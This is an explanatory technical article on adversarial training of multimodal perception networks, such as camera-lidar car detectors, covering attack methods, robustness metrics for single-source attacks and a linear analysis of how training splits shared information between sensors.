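# Adversarial training of multimodal networks against an attack on any one input source

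## Multimodal networks, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

A multimodal neural network computes one output from several kinds of input, such as a car's camera image and laser scan, a video and its soundtrack, or a photograph and its caption. Such networks often perform better than networks with a single input, but an attacker can target any of the inputs. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an image classifier fail, and similar changes to just one input of a multimodal network can make its output wrong. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, adds inputs changed in this way to the training data. Most of its development, and most of the evidence on its drawbacks, comes from work on image classifiers.

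### Sources, branches and fusion

A detector that draws a box around every car in a road scene might have two sources, or input streams. One is a camera, which produces a colour image, and the other is a lidar, a laser scanner that produces a cloud of points in space. A car twenty metres ahead appears as an outline in the image and a cluster of points in the scan, so its position is shared information, which either source can provide alone. The colour of a brake light appears only in the image and the precise distance only in the scan, so these are complementary information. If an attacker corrupts the camera image, the lidar can in principle make up for the lost shared information, but not for the colour of the brake light.

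A multimodal network has to combine its sources at some point, a step called fusion. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built the two basic variants, early and late fusion, from the same detector, YOLOv4. They first converted the lidar point cloud into two image-like maps, one of depth and one of how far each filled-in pixel lies from a real laser point. For early fusion, they stacked these maps on the photograph's red, green and blue channels and fed the resulting five-channel image to the detector, so the first layer can compare a pixel's colour with its depth. For late fusion, they gave each source its own branch, a series of layers that turns raw input into features, which are numbers that summarise edges, shapes and the like. The network then joins the two sets of features, and a common final part computes the boxes. An attack on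 the camera therefore doesn't affect the lidar features before the branches meet.

A score for object detectors should account for both missed objects and false alarms. For a given class, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, here cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Studies of attacks often instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result, usually counting only inputs that the network handled correctly before the attack.

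On unaltered road scenes, Wang and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.361 for early fusion and 0.350 for late fusion, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the lidar alone. With only 202 test scenes, the difference between the two fusion types means little, but the gain over either single source is larger.

### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within a set limit, chosen to make the network's error as large as possible. Write $x_c$ for the camera image, $x_l$ for the lidar scan, $y$ for the correct boxes, $\theta$ for the parameters of the network $f$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from $y$. The attacker looks for perturbations $\delta_c$ and $\delta_l$ that solve

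$$\max_{\delta_c,\,\delta_l} L\big(f(x_c+\delta_c,\;x_l+\delta_l;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_c\|_\infty\le\epsilon_c,\;\;\|\delta_l\|_\infty\le\epsilon_l .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon_c$ and no lidar coordinate by more than $\epsilon_l$. These limits are the perturbation budgets. Setting one of them to zero leaves a single-source attack, which the next section defines formally.

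An attacker who knows the parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes the loss grows by roughly $\delta_c\cdot\nabla_{x_c}L$. The largest growth within the budget therefore comes from moving every pixel value by the full $\epsilon_c$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

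$$\delta_c=\epsilon_c\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_c}L\big).$$

With a budget of 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 becomes 102 or 98. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation, which gets worse with distance from the clean image. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

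$$x_c^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x_c^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_c}L(f(x_c^{(t)},x_l;\theta),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted value. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use a common setting for small images, with a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range and ten steps of 2/255. Four steps in the same direction reach the edge of the budget, and the other six allow the attack to reverse a pixel's change where the gradient has changed sign.

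Perturbation budgets for the different sources of a multimodal network are measured in different units. Wang and colleagues train with a camera budget of 2 colour intensity levels and a lidar budget of 0.3 metres, and warn that the two are not directly comparable. The formula does not determine whether shifting every pixel by two intensity levels is a weaker intervention than shifting every laser point by up to thirty centimetres. Text is even harder to compare, because a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how attacks on images commonly limit the size of the perturbation, while attacks on text swap characters, words or phrases.

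One solution is to measure each budget relative to its source. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) perturb encoded features instead of raw inputs, and start from a budget of $\epsilon_m=\lambda\|x_m\|_F$ for source $m$. The factor $\lambda$ is the same for all sources, and $\|x_m\|_F$ is the overall size of that source's features (the square root of the sum of their squares). This puts the budgets on a common numerical scale, but it does not make the attacks equally easy to carry out. An attacker outside the system alters pixels or sound, and so influences the features only indirectly. A finding that a network is weaker on its camera than on its lidar therefore holds for the two budgets used in the test and may reverse under another pair.

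### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on clean data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_c,x_l,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta_c,\,\delta_l}L\big(f(x_c+\delta_c,\;x_l+\delta_l;\theta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

with the same budgets as before. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For a deep network no practical method finds the inner maximum exactly, so FGSM or PGD supplies an approximation.

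In each training step for the car detector, the trainer draws a batch of scenes, each with an image, a scan and the correct boxes. PGD computes a perturbation of one source, say the camera images, while the parameters stay fixed. The detector processes the altered images with the original scans, and the trainer computes the loss against the original boxes, since the cars have not moved. The trainer then takes a gradient step on the parameters to lower that loss. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed. The trainer of a multimodal network can also choose which source to attack at each step, a choice that does not arise with an image classifier.

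Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because of the inner problem. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass, and PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$ more of each. Three-step PGD therefore takes about four times the computation of ordinary training, and ten-step PGD about eleven times. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four strong classifiers trained with three-step PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) likewise puts the computation for multi-step training at an order of magnitude above that for ordinary training. Attacking several sources separately multiplies the computation for the inner problem again.

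### Fast and free training

The standard adversarial training methods all predate the current wave of multimodal work. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trace their development from Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained against single FGSM steps in 2014, to Madry and colleagues, whose 2017 PGD training became the standard. Two later methods reduce the computation. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which replays each batch several times. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the parameters and the input, so each replay updates the network and improves the perturbation, which carries over to the next replay. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed "fast" adversarial training, which returns to a single FGSM step but starts it from a random point within the allowed perturbation range.

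Pan and Yao reimplemented these methods and many successors on one small network, ResNet-18. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the usual test of robustness.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
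| PGD, with averaged parameters | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| Fast (FGSM from a random start) | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM-PGI (FGSM from earlier perturbations) | 79.7% | 49.9% | 2,647 s |

The best single-step methods come within one percentage point of the best PGD result in well under half the time. The choice of test matters as much as the choice of method. The FGSM-PGI network scores 56.4% against ten-step PGD but 49.9% against AutoAttack, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

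The robust accuracy of fast training also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and Pan and Yao read such swings as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. Single-step training is prone to this failure, in which a network abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still withstands the single-step attack it was trained on. When Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM, its accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The failure can go unnoticed because clean accuracy may rise at the same time. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, it rose from 73% to 80%, while the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero. The training attack was now changing the pixels in a direction unrelated to the harmful one, so the network was in effect training on clean data.

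The training loss does not reveal the collapse in robustness either. Pan moved the parameters in a straight line from a robust average of recent networks to the collapsed network. Along this line, the loss changed by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by about 70% or more.

*SORA* (2026) sorts the many remedies by strategy, including random noise in the attack and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's remedy checks accuracy under PGD after each epoch and, if it has dropped, resets the parameters to their running average. Combined with a suitable single-step method, it prevented lasting collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training. It fails with plain FGSM because the running average drifts along with the parameters. The 37.3% for plain FGSM in the table is partly due to Pan and Yao keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score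 under PGD, which can predate a collapse.

Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both train multimodal networks with fast methods, which take less computation but risk a collapse in robustness. Wang and colleagues at least test with PGD, which would reveal a collapse that testing with FGSM would not.

### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. For example, suppose cars in the training images tend to appear with a faint texture that changes pixel values by only two intensity levels. An ordinary detector becomes more accurate by using this texture. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to two levels can erase the texture or add it to an image of an empty road. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore the texture, which makes it less accurate on clean images, where the texture is a useful clue.

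How much of the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable remains in dispute. More data helps. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without images from a generative model. On the original images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every original, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%, so a gain in one does not always require a loss in the other. However, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The two results are compatible, since scarce data makes the loss larger than it has to be and some loss may remain however much data is used.

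*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. The average loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and few images of each. About half of the architecture matches are approximate, and the newest adversarially trained model dates from 2024.

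Later results on CIFAR-10 are better. The largest network of Wu and colleagues (2025), trained for 10,000 epochs with generated images, reaches 95.8% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy is 75.0%, so it still misclassifies about one image in four under an attack too faint for most people to notice. On ImageNet, at half that budget, Huang and colleagues report 76.9% clean and 55.5% robust accuracy for a mid-sized network. The strongest of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues examined reaches 79.7% and 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images, and giant models trained on web-scale data have scored higher.

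The car detector fared worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the early-fusion network against attacks on the whole camera image, its mAP on clean scenes fell from 0.361 to 0.200. The attack budget was only two intensity levels, a quarter of what is usual for CIFAR-10. They trained from scratch, on a tenth of the available frames and without generated data, so newer training methods might well do better. They attribute the drop to attacks in training that were too strong, and say the detector became too conservative in proposing boxes.

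## What it means to withstand an attack on any one source

Wang and colleagues' car detector lost much of its clean accuracy when they trained it against attacks on the camera. A carmaker might also want protection against an attack on whichever sensor the attacker picks, or on both sensors at once. Some of these requirements are harder to meet than others. Researchers also score robustness to an attack on "any one sensor" in different ways, so the same network can score 60% or 20%.

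### The single-source attack

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, consider a network $f$ with $k$ sources $x_1,\dots,x_k$. Write $x_{-i}$ for all the sources except source $i$. A single-source attack on source $i$ is the perturbation

$$\delta^{(i)}=\arg\max_{\delta\in S_i} L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\;x_{-i};\theta),\,y\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of permitted changes to source $i$. For images and sound, $S_i$ contains every change within the perturbation budget. For text, Yang and colleagues let the attacker replace one word per sentence. Making no change at all is always permitted. The average of this maximum loss over the data measures performance under attack on source $i$, and subtracting the average clean loss gives the network's sensitivity to that source.

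This definition assumes that the attacker knows the network's parameters and, when attacking the camera image, the lidar scan from the same moment, because the best change to the image depends on $x_{-i}$. Yang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who computes the perturbation on a separate single-source classifier and knows neither the other inputs nor how the network fuses them. On kitchen videos, the undefended networks failed almost as completely against this attacker as against the stronger one.

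In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) had already proposed a single loss that covers all sources. They add random noise $\nu_i$ to one source at a time and keep the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{worst}}=\max_{i}\;L\big(f(x_i+\nu_i,\;x_{-i};\theta),\,y\big).$$

Their reasoning is that a car which copes with camera noise but fails with any lidar fault is untrustworthy, because some conditions will fool it consistently. In the adversarial version, the attacker chooses the perturbation as well as the source:

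$$L_{\text{worst}}^{\text{adv}}=\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i}\;L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\;x_{-i};\theta),\,y\big).$$

Kim and Ghosh analysed this version only for a linear classifier, and their experiments use random noise and missing data.

### One fixed source, any one source, all sources

With a camera and a lidar, the attacker's options form three sets of perturbation pairs $(\delta_c,\delta_l)$:

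- one fixed source, here the camera: $A_c=S_c\times\{0\}$
- any one source: the union $A_c\cup A_l$, where $A_l=\{0\}\times S_l$
- all sources together: the product $S_c\times S_l$

If each source were a single number, one could plot the camera change horizontally and the lidar change vertically. The fixed-source set would be a horizontal line segment, the union a cross, and the product the whole rectangle around the cross. The segment lies inside the cross and the cross inside the rectangle, and a larger set can only raise the maximum loss:

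$$\max_{A_c}L\;\le\;\max_{A_c\cup A_l}L\;\le\;\max_{S_c\times S_l}L.$$

A network that withstands every joint attack also withstands every single-source attack with the same budgets. If the joint attack has smaller budgets, it no longer covers the strongest single-source attacks, and the implication fails. The implication also relies on exact worst cases, which PGD only approximates, so testing with joint attacks does not replace testing each source. Wang and colleagues' results for the car detector fit the theory. They found that adversarial training on one sensor, alone or together with the other, could make that sensor robust, but that overall robustness required joint training.

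A model that withstands an attack on any one source can still fail when several are attacked together. Suppose a classifier adds a camera score to a lidar score and is correct when the total is above zero. On a clean scene the total is 4. An attack on the camera can lower it by up to 3 and an attack on the lidar by up to 2, so either attack alone leaves the total positive, but both together can bring it to −1. In general, if the attacks can lower the total by $a_c$ and $a_l$, single-source robustness requires a clean total above $\max(a_c,a_l)$, while joint robustness requires one above $a_c+a_l$. Joint training therefore prepares this classifier for a drop of 5, although a single-source attacker can cause a drop of at most 3. The difference is even larger for a majority vote of three single-source classifiers that are all correct on clean data. The vote stays correct under any attack on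 one source, however large, but fails once the attacker flips two of the classifiers.

An attacker could also split the effort between sources. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study a similar attack on image classifiers, which combines two types of perturbation scaled by fractions that add up to one. For two sources, such attacks fill in the diamond whose corners are the tips of the cross. In the additive example, a split attack lowers the total by a weighted average of 3 and 2, so it never does more damage than the camera attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove the corresponding result for linear classifiers and norm-bounded perturbations, and their CIFAR-10 networks behaved much the same way. But a mixture of pixel noise and small rotations was stronger than either alone. A fusion layer that multiplies camera features by lidar features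 isn't additive either, so its single-source robustness may not extend to split attacks.

The product set is also difficult for defences designed for a single input. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) limit how many elements of each source the attacker may change, and point out that a single limit on the whole input does not describe this set. If the attacker may change 100 pixels and 10 audio frames, a combined limit of 110 would also permit 110 changed audio frames. This problem disappears for the largest-entry norm, since dividing each source by its budget turns the rectangle into a square. They guarantee predictions against attacks on all sources, but also cite an attack that undermined a fused driving system through the camera alone, which is considered the cheaper sensor to compromise. Against such an attacker, the fixed-source set may be the realistic one.

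### Which source is the worst?

The phrase "worst source" does not specify how often the attacker may choose which source to attack. Suppose a camera attack makes the network fail on images 1 to 4 of a ten-image test set, and a lidar attack makes it fail on images 5 to 8.

| Attacker's choice | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera for all ten images | 5 to 10 | 60% |
| Lidar for all ten images | 1 to 4, 9, 10 | 60% |
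| One source for images 1 to 5, one for 6 to 10 | 5, 9, 10 | 30% |
| One source for each image | 9, 10 | 20% |

No attack in the table alters both sources of the same image. The 30% also depends on which images share a batch. With images 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9 in one batch and the rest in the other, accuracy would be 60%.

In terms of losses, choosing once gives the maximum of the averages, and choosing for each example gives the average of the maxima, which is at least as high:

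$$\max_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_i}L\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L\Big].$$

A network's robust accuracy against attacks on each source separately does not determine its accuracy when the attacker can choose which source to attack for each image. If a network with two sources scores 60% against each attack, the share of images it classifies correctly whichever source is attacked can range from 20%, if the attacks break different images, to 60%, if they break the same ones.

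Kim and Ghosh use all three readings. They write the definition for a single example, analyse it as the larger of two expected losses, and take the maximum over a batch in training. Yang and colleagues report one score per attacked source, so the image-by-image accuracy is unknown.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, test several types of perturbation on each image and count it as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 44.9%, 61.7% and 39.4% under three types of perturbation separately and 34.9% by the stricter count, 4.5 points below its lowest separate score. The difference was one point for another classifier, which was trained with an attack that chooses among the three types at every step. The difference could well be larger for attacks on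 different sensors. An image close to the decision boundary is probably vulnerable to every type of pixel change, but camera and lidar attacks may succeed on different scenes, because darkness weakens the camera and distance thins out the lidar scan.

The right score depends on the attacker. Someone who has stickers but no laser will attack the camera every time, so a score for the whole test set describes that threat well. Someone who uploads videos to a moderated website can alter the picture in one and the soundtrack in the next, so the image-by-image score is more suitable. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst case for each input a more natural measure of security, and the average over perturbation types a clearer measure of trade-offs between those types.

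### The lowest score and the gap between sources

Average precision does not split up neatly by image, because it ranks the boxes from all images together. Kim and Ghosh therefore compute it over the whole test set, once with each source corrupted, and report two summary measures:

$$\text{minAP}=\min_i \text{AP}_i,\qquad \text{maxDiffAP}=\max_{i,j}\,|\text{AP}_i-\text{AP}_j|.$$

AVOD, a detector that locates cars in three dimensions from camera and lidar, had an average precision of 76.4% on clean data for easy scenes. When random noise was added to one sensor at a time, its lowest average precision (minAP) was 47.4%, and the difference between the two sensors (maxDiffAP) was 26.7 points. Its precision was therefore still about 74% when the noise was on the less sensitive sensor.

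A small gap does not by itself indicate robustness. Yang and colleagues' undefended networks recognised 0.0% of kitchen actions whichever of three sources was attacked, so the gap was zero. A network with a larger gap can also perform better in the worst case. On hard scenes, one of Kim and Ghosh's noise-trained detectors had a minAP of 56.8% and a gap of 7.5 points, while another had a minAP of 55.9% and a gap of 2.9 points. Neither measure reveals the problem in the ten-image example, where the lowest accuracy is 60% and the gap is zero.

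Both measures also depend on the strength of the corruption. Kim and Ghosh used noise with a standard deviation of about 191 colour levels for the camera and 15 centimetres for the lidar, which are no easier to compare than perturbation budgets. Different budgets don't fully explain the gaps between sources, because some sources were still clearly more vulnerable than others when Zhang and colleagues attacked them one at a time with the same relative strength.

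### A reference model without the attacked source

To gauge how high a network could score under a single-source attack, Yang and colleagues train a separate model for each attack, using only the clean sources. They call it an oracle because using it amounts to knowing exactly which source to ignore.

The reference model helps to separate two causes of a low score: losing the information in the attacked source and failing to use the clean sources. On the kitchen videos, an ordinary network recognised 30.2% of actions from picture, motion and sound, and the reference model without the picture recognised 21.9%. A network that detected an attack on the picture and ignored the picture would therefore still lose about eight points, because the picture contains information that the other sources lack. A score well below 21.9% means that the network also failed to use the clean sources. For cars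 in street scenes, the sources share most of their information, and leaving out the camera lowered average precision only from 93.5% to 90.4%.

The reference model is a fair upper bound for a network that can do no better than detect the attacked source and discard it. The defence of Yang and colleagues roughly fits this description, because it keeps the branches from ordinary training and trains only the fusion. Those branches are easy to attack, so the features of the attacked source are worth little. The bound is also fair if the attack budget is large enough to erase all the useful information in the source. Reaching the bound can still be difficult, because a real network has to identify the attacked source itself. With only two sources, a disagreement between them does not show which one was attacked. Yang and colleagues restrict their study to three or more.

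Robust branches could exceed the ceiling when the attack budget is small. Changing each pixel by two intensity levels cannot make a red brake light look dark, so a robust camera branch could still recognise the light, while a reference model without a camera has no information about its colour. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their reference model as a bound for methods that do not learn robust features through adversarial training of the whole network.

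There is little evidence so far that robust branches exceed the ceiling set by the reference model. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a whole network to judge whether film reviews were positive, it scored 69.94% under attacks on the text, compared with 69.82% for the reference model. That difference is too small to mean much, and the network scored below the reference model under attacks on sound or video. The gains were clearer on kitchen videos when the attacker knew only one source. Their defended network beat the reference model in all nine of those comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The perturbed source was presumably still useful under these weaker attacks, so a score above the ceiling can reflect a weak attack rather than a robust branch.

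### When one attack reaches several sources

Kim and Ghosh focus on one source because each source may have its own sensing device, so a physical attack on one need not corrupt the others. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that several sources rarely fail together, particularly if the sensors are not coupled. This is plausible for stickers, which change colours but not shapes, and for lasers aimed at a lidar, but less so for an uploaded video, where one person controls both picture and sound.

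Some of the sources in Yang and colleagues' experiments are coupled too. The motion input for kitchen videos is optical flow, which software computes from the video frames, and one of the two depth maps for street scenes comes from a pair of cameras. An attacker who alters the camera's view changes both the picture and the input derived from it. To perturb only one, they need access to the data inside the system.

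Attack research has concentrated on single sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, and the attacks alter more than one sensor in only four of them. About a third of the studies propose sensor fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe.

Physical objects are a hard case because a camera and a lidar both register their shape. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) shift the surface points of a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. At each step they simulate the resulting image and laser scan, and use gradients to find a shape that the fused system will miss. The resulting cone looks slightly worn or broken. Their objects evaded the fusion algorithms of two open-source driving systems in more than 90% of cases. In simulation, a car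 running one of these systems hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A 3D-printed version escaped lidar detection in 107 of 108 frames recorded from a real vehicle.

A change in shape $s$ produces the pair of perturbations $(\delta_c(s),\delta_l(s))$. In the earlier plot, these pairs lie away from the axes, so the cross does not contain them, and a network that is robust to any single-source attack may still fail against such an object. The rectangle contains them only if its budgets are large enough. Where the cone's outline moves, road replaces cone in the image, so a pixel can change by a hundred intensity levels, far more than the two levels that Wang and colleagues allowed in training. Raising the budgets that far would cover the object, but it would also admit many combinations of image and scan that no real object could produce.

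## How training divides shared information between sources: a linear example

When a camera and a lidar both measure a car's position, a network can use either measurement or a mixture of the two. Every mixture works equally well on clean data, so clean accuracy does not show how badly the network will fail when one sensor is attacked. Kim and Ghosh study this with a linear model, which is simple enough that the effect of each kind of training can be worked out by hand.

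### Two copies of the same information

Suppose a model has to compute how hard a car should brake. The right answer $y$ depends on the camera's complementary features $z_1$ (such as the colour of a brake light), the lidar's complementary features $z_2$ (the precise distance) and the shared features $z_3$ (the position of the car ahead). Kim and Ghosh assume that $y$ is a weighted sum:

$$y=\beta_1^\top z_1+\beta_2^\top z_2+\beta_3^\top z_3 .$$

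The camera delivers $x_1=(z_1,z_3)$ and the lidar delivers $x_2=(z_2,z_3)$, so the model receives the shared features twice. It needs a weight for each copy, $g_1$ for the camera's and $g_2$ for the lidar's:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(\beta_1^\top z_1+g_1^\top z_3)+(\beta_2^\top z_2+g_2^\top z_3).$$

On clean data the two copies are identical, so only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Any split with $g_1+g_2=\beta_3$ therefore always gives the right answer.

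How the shared weight is split affects the output once one of the copies is wrong. Suppose each group has a single feature, with a weight of 1 for the camera's own feature, 1 for the lidar's own and a total of 10 for the shared one. The model puts 0.5 of the shared weight on the camera's copy and 9.5 on the lidar's. If both camera features are too high by 0.1, the output is too high by 0.15. The same error in both lidar features makes the output too high by 1.05, seven times as much.

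Ordinary training can avoid such a lopsided split. When a least-squares problem has many exact solutions, the standard formula returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Kim and Ghosh point out that this solution divides the shared weight evenly. But an even split is not always the most robust.

### The best split under random noise

Kim and Ghosh first add random noise to one source at a time. The noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent from feature to feature, so noise in the camera's copy of $z_3$ leaves the lidar's copy intact. The expected squared errors with noise in the camera and in the lidar are

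$$L_1=\sigma^2\big(\|\beta_1\|_2^2+\|g_1\|_2^2\big),\qquad L_2=\sigma^2\big(\|\beta_2\|_2^2+\|g_2\|_2^2\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

Worst-source training minimises the larger of the two. The best $g_1$ is a multiple of $\beta_3$, because any component of $g_1$ at right angles to $\beta_3$ needs an opposite component in $g_2$ to cancel it, and this raises both errors. So $g_1=a\beta_3$ and $g_2=(1-a)\beta_3$, where $a$ is the camera's share. Raising $a$ increases $L_1$ and, up to $a=1$, decreases $L_2$, so the larger error is smallest where the two are equal. With $B_i$ short for $\|\beta_i\|_2^2$, that happens at

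$$a=\frac12+\frac{B_2-B_1}{2B_3}.$$

The source with less weight on its own features takes more of the shared weight. If the formula gives a value above 1, the lidar's own features cause so much error that the camera should take all the shared weight. If the value is below 0, the lidar should take all of it.

The camera's best share is 62.5% when the squared norms are 1 for the camera's own weights, 2 for the lidar's own weights and 4 for the shared weights. The table gives the errors in units of $\sigma^2$.

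| Shared weight on the camera | Error, noise in camera | Error, noise in lidar | Larger error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 62.5% | 2.5625 | 2.5625 | 2.5625 | 5.125 |
| 100% | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Training with noise in both sources at once minimises the sum, which is lowest for an even split. The larger single-source error is then 3, about 17% above the best possible value.

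### From noise to attacks

Random errors in many features partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that all push the output in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, because the direction of the gradient is the same everywhere. An attack that changes each feature by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the score of the correct class by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a hundred weights of 0.1 each, that is $10\epsilon$. Independent random noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ in each feature typically moves the same score by only about $\epsilon$.

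Training on noise therefore prepares a network poorly for attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then attacked them with FGSM. A network trained with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to every pixel misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%.

In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh apply the linear model to attacks. The label $y$ is now 1 or −1, the sign of $f$ is the predicted class, and the margin $m=yf$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The training loss is the logistic loss $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$. An attack on the camera lowers the margin by $\epsilon p_1$ and an attack on the lidar lowers it by $\epsilon p_2$, with the penalties

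$$p_1=\|\beta_1\|_1+\|g_1\|_1,\qquad p_2=\|\beta_2\|_1+\|g_2\|_1 .$$

The penalties depend on the weights but not on the scene, so the same source is the most damaging one to attack in every scene. An attacker therefore gains nothing by choosing a source for each scene separately.

Suppose the camera's own weights and the lidar's own weights each have an L1 norm (sum of absolute values) of 1, and the shared weights have an L1 norm of 2. If a fraction $a$ of the shared weight is on the camera and the rest is on the lidar, the camera's penalty is $p_1=1+2a$ and the lidar's is $p_2=3-2a$. Worst-source training gives $a=\tfrac12$, which makes both penalties 2.

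### Joint training leaves the split open

A joint attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon(p_1+p_2)$. In the example, $p_1+p_2$ is 4 for every share between 0 and 1, so all these splits are equally good under joint training. One of them puts all the shared weight on the camera, which gives a camera penalty of 3 instead of 2.

Kim and Ghosh nevertheless conclude that joint training defends equally well against single-source attacks if the sources are balanced, meaning that the L1 norms of their own weights differ by no more than the L1 norm of the shared weights. The example meets this condition, since the two sources' own weights have equal norms. The last step of the proof is wrong. Kim and Ghosh correctly derive that the two penalties must be equal at the best split, but then give the solution as any division of each shared feature in proportions between 0 and 1, which drops this requirement.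 Their formulas imply, although their paper does not state it, that joint training permits the best split, among many others, but does not select it. This is also true for unbalanced sources, where the best split puts all the shared weight on one source.

Joint training does exclude some bad splits. A model could put 150% of the shared weight on the camera and −50% on the lidar and still be perfect on clean data, but joint training would exclude it because its penalties, 4 and 2, add up to 6.

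The difference between noise and attacks comes from the shape of the penalty. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) analyzes regression with two identical input variables. A strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squared weights, forces the two weights to be equal. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights does not determine how the weight is divided, because shifting weight from one variable to the other does not change the sum. Joint noise has the effect of the squared penalty, and a joint attack has the effect of the absolute penalty.

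In practice, the optimiser determines the split. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent on the worst-case loss of a linear classifier tends towards the robust solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, unlimited training time and data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. With two identical copies of the shared features, this solution splits their weight evenly. That is the best split in the example, but only because the two sources' own weights have equal L1 norms. If the L1 norm of the lidar's own weights were 2, an even split would give penalties of 2 and 3, while giving the camera 75% of the shared weight would make both penalties 2.5. The split also depends on the architecture. When each weight is written as a difference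 of two squares, gradient descent instead favours a small sum of absolute weights, which leaves the split undetermined.

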